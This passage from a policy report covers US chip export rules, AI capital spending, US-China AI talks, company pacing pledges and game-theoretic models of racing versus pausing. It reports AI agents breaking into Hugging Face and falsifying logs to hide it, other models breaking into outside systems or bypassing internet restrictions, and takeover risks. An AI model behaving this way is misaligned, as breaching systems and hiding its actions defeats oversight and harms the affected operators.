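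A data-centre owner cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between sites that work as one system, because the bureau counts them together. Customers may still be able to rent chips at several unconnected sites, but this is much less useful for a large training run. Data centres already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

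Enforcement depends on what data centres know about their customers. If a data centre will not explain who is using its chips, the exporter must assume that the use breaks export rules, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A licence may be needed even for a non-Chinese customer if it is training models for a Chinese company. The bureau also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

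The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, and had supported a bill that would have expanded its authority over remote access. The bureau now claims that its 2023 controls already covered some of these arrangements. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the administration over whether to issue it.

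The exemption for American companies may matter most to new competitors. Microsoft could put a data centre in Malaysia without the new destination licence, while a Malaysian company buying the same chips would need one. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved organisations. These rules encourage countries to host American companies rather than control large amounts of compute themselves.

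The limits on chip designers could also slow countries that want to replace Nvidia's chips with their own. Holland & Knight notes that designers from Israel cannot qualify for the easier "authorized" status, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption. A country that designs its own chips may therefore still need Washington's consent if it relies on a foreign factory to make them.

Such pressure could also push countries towards Beijing. Indonesia is on the list of five and is a founding member of WAICO. Mediafax's *China vrea să conducă lumea în era AI* names Brazil as a founder too, and reports that Indonesia hopes membership will bring investment in high-technology industry. Neither country can yet get large numbers of advanced chips from China, so for now the rule will probably reduce what their companies build.

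### What is driving the spending?

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft is the best simple measure of the American buildout. It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but data centres account for most of the recent increase. The figures below are rounded.

| Year | Spending by the four | Growth | New competitors and related events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $151 billion | | |
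| 2024 | $246 billion | 63% | IndiaAI Mission approved |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 67% | DeepSeek's R1, EU gigafactory plan, Gulf deals, Korean contest |
| 2026, as planned in February | $650 billion | 59% | WAICO founded, Korean models improve |

The four companies' spending was already growing by 63% a year before DeepSeek's shock or the Gulf deals, and it grew only slightly faster in 2025. At 63% growth, they would have spent $401 billion that year instead of $410 billion. New competitors may still have added more than $9 billion, since growth might have slowed without them. Some of the companies raised their plans again during 2026, so growth this year will probably be higher than the table shows. The timing of those increases does not link them to a new competitor.

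Commercial demand explains more. In February 2025, the four companies planned to spend a total of about $320 billion that year, and they ended up spending about $90 billion more. Alphabet attributed its July increase to demand from cloud customers, and Microsoft and Amazon repeatedly said they could not build fast enough to meet demand. Companies have an interest in describing their spending this way, but their cloud sales were also growing quickly.

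Much of that demand comes from competition among American AI developers. In January 2026, Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted future sales, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, said in July 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg accepted that Meta might waste a couple of hundred billion dollars but thought being too slow was the greater danger. Both mainly worried that other companies would reach the next stage of AI first.

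Finance has made the buildout possible, though it is no longer especially cheap. The largest cloud companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to The Brussels Times. Investors wanted about 1.15 percentage points above the benchmark rate to hold AI-linked debt, compared with 0.78 for similar companies in general. On $350 billion, that difference costs about $1.3 billion a year, too little to deter companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions. It would be much more serious if investors refused to lend at any reasonable rate.

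The entrants' direct contribution is small by comparison. If Stargate UAE costs $30 billion over three years, that is $10 billion a year, and Google's and Microsoft's plans for India add roughly $7 billion a year. Together they come to less than 3% of the $650 billion. Even if this total misses half of the relevant projects, the share is below 6%. Some of this money would have paid for data centres elsewhere if these countries had not offered sites.

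New entrants may indirectly cause the leaders to speed up out of fear of a newcomer, but this effect is too small to see in these figures. Competition with China has had more influence, especially on export policy and Washington's reluctance to regulate. But most of the spending since 2023 would probably have happened even if no other country had entered, because American companies were serving customers and competing with one another.

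## What have companies and governments agreed to so far?

No agreement between the United States and China limits how fast either may develop AI. The two governments have agreed to talk, to alert each other to serious incidents and to keep people involved in some military decisions. The only limits on development so far are those individual companies have placed on themselves, mostly for a few weeks.

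A dialogue commits the parties to exchange information. A limit on use restricts what people may do with an AI system, or who may have it. A limit on development restricts the training and research that produce more capable systems, and only this kind of limit is a slowdown. For example, a government could keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and still train larger models.

| Date | Agreement or announcement | Kind |
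|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US-China talks in Geneva | Dialogue |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Limit on use |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Dialogue |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Request for a limit on development |
| August–September 2026 | Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Temporary limits on development |
| September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic promise to admit outside evaluators | Inspection without a limit |
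| September 2026 | US-China incident channel and further talks | Dialogue |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | Unwritten limit on use |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Limits on development at one company |

### Geneva and Lima

The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame mismatched delegations, since Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, thinks the problem was deeper and that Chinese officials see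 any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", a suspicion that better-matched delegations would not resolve.

That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, so AI could still help to detect incoming missiles, for example, although the Los Angeles Times describes the statement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

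MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce the promise. It is easy to believe because neither country wanted to break it. For the same reason, it is a weak precedent for a slowdown, which would require each side to give up something it wants.

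### The three summits of 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, changed this. It had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which alarmed both governments. After the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that there would be a dialogue.

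The September summit in Washington produced written commitments. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Both announce a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with a meeting in or by November. Neither quoted passage mentions the speed of development.

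The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. One likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide it. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital, a prompt message from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident, but the channel would not delay the training of more capable agents.

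Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, which is much more general than the agreement Bessent described.

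Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said it covered "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing its target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, which would allow a commander to approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which version the presidents accepted. The United States has meanwhile announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

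Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have published results from such an exchange by the start of December. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami that month, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

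### Washington's reasons

After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). In November he announced "joint guardrails" with China. He told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

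The administration treats competition and military safeguards as separate subjects. Bessent told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead in the AI race, and that keeping people involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". By this reasoning, guardrails limit how AI is used, so Washington can accept them without slowing model training.

The administration has also restricted who can use some American models. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of it with more safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the administration's unpublished rules for new models a de facto licensing system and notes that they exempt Chinese open-weight models. These restrictions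 can delay a release, but a company can keep training while it waits.

US officials have given two reasons for refusing to slow down. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the real obstacle, evidence that China would pause could persuade Washington to pause too, as in a trust dilemma. But the magazine article *MAD problem* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal in April that it would be "game over" if America did not win in AI. A government that believes this would prefer to race even if China stopped, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's repeated claim that the winner in AI "wins" suggests the same preference. The Center for American Progress hopes that Chinese cooperation could change Bessent's calculation, but admits that it might not.

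### Beijing's reasons

Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that could keep the country in second place. Some also suspect that American companies use safety concerns to control how AI develops.

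In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown but also supported restricting China's access to chips and chip-making equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. This gave China some reason to worry, and its Foreign Ministry responded to his call by complaining about "vicious competition".

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and adds 4 a year, while export controls leave China with 3 units and let it add only 1. If both stop frontier training for a year but keep building data centres, they will have 14 and 4 units when training resumes. The gap will have grown from 7 to 10 units, even though the pause applied equally to both. The American side sees export controls as a way to slow down without losing its lead, but Beijing would see a slowdown under those controls as a way of preserving that lead.

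Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting out two principles that many observers took as China's conditions. It said the United States should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and should prove that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to accept them. The post singled out Anthropic and called for third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits. That is generous, because the audits do not start until January 2028 and the law is a single state's.

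American officials are suspicious too. The Los Angeles Times reports that they have come to regret earlier agreements, including China's entry into the World Trade Organization, because they think these put American companies at a disadvantage. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in artificial general intelligence as it claims. If he is right, China could present a chip shortage as restraint and ask for concessions in return.

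### What the companies have promised

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter did not define what pacing would involve. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pacing as soon as possible. However, the Center for American Progress notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted a formal pause.

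Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was beginning to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this process could outpace people's ability to control it. He also warned that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce such risks, though he thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

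Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit use, but the race inside the laboratories would continue.

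The plan's opponents disagree with one another. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account, reports that Mark Zuckerberg wanted companies to police themselves without a "cartel", while David Sacks argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he believed AI could end humanity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are dangerous but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

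### Pauses after accidents

Companies have paused some training, mainly to repair their safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned frontier run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its own models broke into outside systems, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

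OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. This time the pause covered training and other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses show that a frontier company can stop expensive work at short notice, even with rivals close behind. They had a clear purpose and a natural end, since the company could resume once it had fixed the fault. A slowdown meant to give safety research another year would cost far more, and deciding when to end it would be harder.

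### A pledge that depends on the lead

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

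The reasoning is similar to Washington's. If a careful company stops while a careless one is close behind, the careless one may reach the dangerous capability first. But the condition removes the promise to pause when competition is most intense. Suppose a significant lead means three months. A company five months ahead could pause for about two months before its rival came close enough to release it from the commitment. A company two months ahead would have no duty to pause. If every company adopted this rule, only the leader could ever be required to pause.

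Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker. If he is right, Anthropic would seldom have to pause.

### Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic has nevertheless gone beyond that minimum. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation that would include speed limits. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

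Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. Amodei reportedly puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most, so if every American company waited six weeks, they would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But the others did not wait. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic itself released two on 9 November.

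It is hard to tell how much of the delay was restraint. Anthropic had disclosed in its stock market prospectus in October that it was postponing the training to protect the model from theft. Critics accused Amodei of presenting a missed deadline as a moral choice. The company may have needed the time for security and also wanted to set an example. If so, the delay shows little about what it would give up for safety alone.

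Anthropic also introduced a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, except in safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). If a company trained a new frontier model every ten weeks, a 14-day wait would take up a fifth of each cycle, and a 90-day wait would outlast the cycle. The company could keep using the previous model for research during the wait, so the 14-day rule only delays its use of the new model's additional ability by two weeks.

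Outside evaluators could at least check whether Anthropic obeys such rules. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have worked inside the company since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The blogger thezvi welcomes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

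### What analysts expect from governments

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, expects the most important decisions to come from within each country. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the risks because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would share it even with an adversary. He concedes that parallel measures may not be enough.

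MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the talks to cover a short list of technical problems, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. They would keep export controls off the agenda and would not seek a treaty or even shared norms. Like Sheehan, they reject bargaining in which one side restrains itself in return for a concession from the other. Their approach could make AI safer in both countries, but it cannot produce a mutual slowdown, because each side would slow down only if the other did.

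The Center for American Progress saw a possible opening in September. It argued that Beijing had a selfish reason to talk, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The centre proposed that the two governments:

- set up an emergency channel
- define a "genuine security threat"
- create a working group on pacing
- commit to publishing research on alignment and control
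- issue a joint presidential statement about loss of control.

The summit established the channel and set a date for more talks, though not specifically about the pace of AI development. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also leaves open the possibility that the two leaders could slow it.

Events so far fit the cautious forecasts better. Chris McGuire had hoped for modest limits on both countries' AI capabilities, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. After the September summit, he told a panel that its limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

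### Has development slowed?

There is little sign that AI progress has slowed. Freedom Bunker reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast in November 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI doing AI research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The summer pauses may have slowed progress somewhat, but not enough to reverse the trend. The November delay came too late to affect these figures, and it can slow overall progress at the frontier only if Anthropic's rivals do not use the time to get ahead.

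A law could also make them wait. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders support legislation, but Trump could veto it. The waiting period Amodei proposes would apply only to American companies, so the administration could also repeat Bessent's objection that the Chinese would not be pausing.

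## When would two rivals each prefer to slow down?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the United States cannot pause because China won't. That leaves open whether Washington would want to pause if China did. In two models published in 2026, whether a self-interested competitor would hold back depends heavily on how dangerous it believes racing to be.

### How bad would a loss of control have to be?

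Roussel and colleagues model two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. One of them eventually builds it. Winning safely is worth 1, and four quantities determine the other payoffs:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the size of the stronger state's lead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so it gets nothing if W is 1.
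- The cost of losing control (C) uses the gain from a safe win as its unit. If C is 4, a loss of control is worth −4 to both states, whichever of them caused it.
- Uncertainty (σ) determines how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always succeeds.

A state that pauses takes every precaution and causes no disaster if it wins. A state that races gains 0.15 in speed, on the same scale as Δ, but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% chance on surveys of AI researchers, so it is a reasonable assumption rather than a measurement.

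Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both do the same thing, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.15/0.1</sup>), or 81.8%. Racing alone is worth 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and pausing together is worth 0.5 to each, so pausing together is better when C is above about 1.6.

A state whose rival is certain to race needs a stronger reason to pause. Pausing alone gives the state an 18.2% chance of winning and leaves it exposed to the rival's mistakes, so pausing is worth 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C. Racing too is worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing alone is therefore better only when C is above about 8.9.

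| What a state gets | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is 4, the game is a trust dilemma, which they call Trust. When C is 10, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

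The trust the states need falls quickly as C rises. When C is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. When C is 4, 31% is enough. So a government that fears a loss of control more can pause on weaker evidence that its rival will too.

C determines how much risk a government would take to avoid defeat. If it had to choose between certain defeat by its rival and a gamble that ends in either victory or a loss of control, it would accept a risk of losing control of up to 1/(1 + C). That limit is 39% for a government at the lower threshold and 10% for one at the upper threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about officials who would tolerate a double-digit risk to avoid falling behind. Such officials would pause only if they trusted their rival to do the same, and might not pause even then.

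### What a lead changes

The thresholds move when one state is ahead. The table keeps the other assumptions and shows the values of C that produce each outcome.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Restraint depends on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
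| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When the lead is small, the follower is harder to persuade to pause. With a gap of 0.1, it has a 27% chance of winning if both pause and a 62% chance if it races while the leader pauses, so it must fear disaster more before it prefers to pause. If both governments are fearful enough, the leader is willing to pause without waiting for a promise, and the follower then prefers to pause too.

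When the gap is 0.2, the leader may pause while the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader expects to win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by cutting corners.

Restraint becomes easier if losing is less bad. For equal rivals, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9. Increasing the role of luck by doubling σ to 0.2 also reduces the first threshold to 0.8, but it reduces the second further, to 2.2, because a small gain in speed is then less likely to decide who wins.

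In the model, a pause means that both states keep developing carefully and one of them still wins. If a pause stopped work altogether, a state that raced alone would be sure to finish first, and the lower threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to 2.3, assuming they value a standstill as much as an even chance of winning safely. The threshold would be higher still for a government that badly wants superintelligence, because it would value a standstill less.

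Roussel and colleagues also note that the states choose only once and the race ends when one of them succeeds. In reality, the loser might keep going and cause a disaster of its own.

### Keeping pace with safety research

A government can change its mind if its rival speeds up. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with two firms that can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing.

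This progress sets a safety threshold. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above this threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) may grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth, which the firms have to weigh against the risk.

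Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly as the real one, which may rise over time. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose that α is 60% a year, β is 40%, and safety advances at half the racing speed. Each firm then grows 20% a year if both race and 10% if both pace, so pacing is better once the effective hazard exceeds 10% a year.

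In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour. An outcome can be better for both sides without being an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, however, pacing becomes an equilibrium exactly when both firms prefer it to a joint race. Each firm immediately sees if the other speeds up and can respond by racing forever, so a firm that broke away would end up in the joint race it likes less.

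But racing can also be an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens would give up (1 − g)α in growth by slowing down, and the rival's progress would still reduce its profits. It keeps racing unless the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 30% a year in the example.

| Effective hazard in the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing only |
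| 10–30% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 30% a year | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

At a constant hazard of 20%, two firms that discount future profits at 25% a year would value pacing at 6.7 times their current annual profit and racing at 4 times. They could still race if each expected the other to.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less speed by pacing. If safety advanced at 0.8 of racing speed instead of 0.5, the two cut-offs in the example would fall from 10% to 4% and from 30% to 12%. Restraint is also easier for patient firms, which give more weight to dangers that grow later in the race.

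Under the pacing strategy, the leading firm holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then they pace together. The leader accepts this only if the frontier is not too far ahead of safety. Otherwise it would lose too much growth by waiting, and its existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. A government that puts off slowing down could therefore have less reason to slow down later.

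Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments probably care more about relative position than firms do, which would bring β closer to α. If β were 55% in the example instead of 40%, neither side would gain much from racing together, so pacing together would be better once the hazard exceeded 2.5% a year. The upper cut-off would stay at 30%. Two governments focused on relative power could therefore have good reason to want a joint slowdown and still be unable to avoid a race.

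### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Companies often use new AI models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice immediately that they have sped up. In another version of the model, each firm learns of the other's progress only after a fixed delay, L. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of (1 − g)L. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater keeps that lead and the extra profits it brings.

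Pacing can then fail even though both firms prefer it to racing. In the example, with a constant hazard of 12% a year, pacing lasts only if cheating is detected within about eight months. At 15%, the limit is about 20 months. Once the hazard reaches 30%, a firm would pace however long detection took, because racing is too dangerous even with a head start.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators inside the company. The evaluators at Anthropic could help, but only if rivals learn what they find. Governments would need similar access to each other's projects, which is much harder to arrange.

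### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Supporters of racing accept many of the dangers, but *Against racing to AGI* identifies four beliefs that lead them to favour it anyway: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, disputes this reasoning and summarises it as "if we don't build it, then they will".

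Racing may have other benefits. Safety researchers can learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, and may eventually use AI to do some of the research. If AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, delaying it would also leave people sick and poor for longer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives is dangerous because rivals may misjudge each other, so speeding up could make relations more stable. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading to corner-cutting.

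According to Roussel and colleagues, the model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND includes what states earn from AI on the way to AGI, and what they believe about costs and about when AGI will arrive. A state that profits from each step has a reason to continue even if it doubts that it will finish first.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is a mistake even if its supporters' assumptions are true. If superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a reason to attack before the United States finishes building it. They consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be visible in its electricity use, supply chains and staffing. Or China might expect to finish first, but then the race would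 be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem. If China can steal American research, the United States will not keep its lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman also point out that whoever controlled an American superintelligence could overpower the rest of the country, so winning might destroy the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

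Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on the number of things that could go wrong. They list a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to dismiss the others. Five independent risks of 3% each would give a 14% chance of at least one occurring.

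Katzke and Futerman show where the two sides differ with an example in which American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. The officials also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%.

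That conclusion assumes that racing carries no other serious risk and that China's decision does not depend on America's. If racing also brought a 12% chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be about 21%, and holding back would be slightly better. If a verified agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, holding back would be better even if racing carried only the original 10% risk.

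The main disagreement is about what would happen to the winner. Katzke and Futerman think that a rational government would not want to build superintelligence first if it knew that its rival had stopped, because winning would put its own survival at risk. Aschenbrenner would presumably still expect the United States to want to build it if China stopped, since he thinks a comfortable lead would give the United States enough time to make the technology safe.

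A small change in the estimated risk can decide whether a rival prefers to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' example of equal rivals, if the gain in speed stays the same, pausing together is better than racing alone when p(1 + C) exceeds about 0.39. Here p is the risk from racing, and C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. This requires a C of about 1.6 at a risk of 15%, 6.8 at 5%, and more than 18 at 2%. Two officials could agree that losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and still disagree about racing because one put the risk at 2% and the other at 15%.

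Beliefs about the rival matter most to governments that would prefer mutual restraint but do not trust the other side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible and argue that a government can influence its opponent's choice. They have a good case based on the evidence about Chinese policy so far, but even if China is not racing today, it could start later.

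### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat the prospect of a preventive attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it could keep both sides from racing even if they had no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres.

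Even an unreliable threat of sabotage could change the incentives. In Roussel and colleagues' example with equal rivals and a C of 1, racing alone is worth 0.57 and pausing together is worth 0.50. If successful sabotage left the racing state with nothing, a 13% chance of success would be enough to make pausing together more attractive than racing alone. The two states would then be in a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

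The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the same example, a state that pauses while the other races can expect 0.06. If an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the other state's project and restoring the value of a joint pause, and no chance of escalating, attacking is worth about 0.28. But if nuclear war is worth −5, even a 5% chance of it makes attacking worse than not attacking. A threat of a quiet cyberattack is much more believable than a threat of a missile strike.

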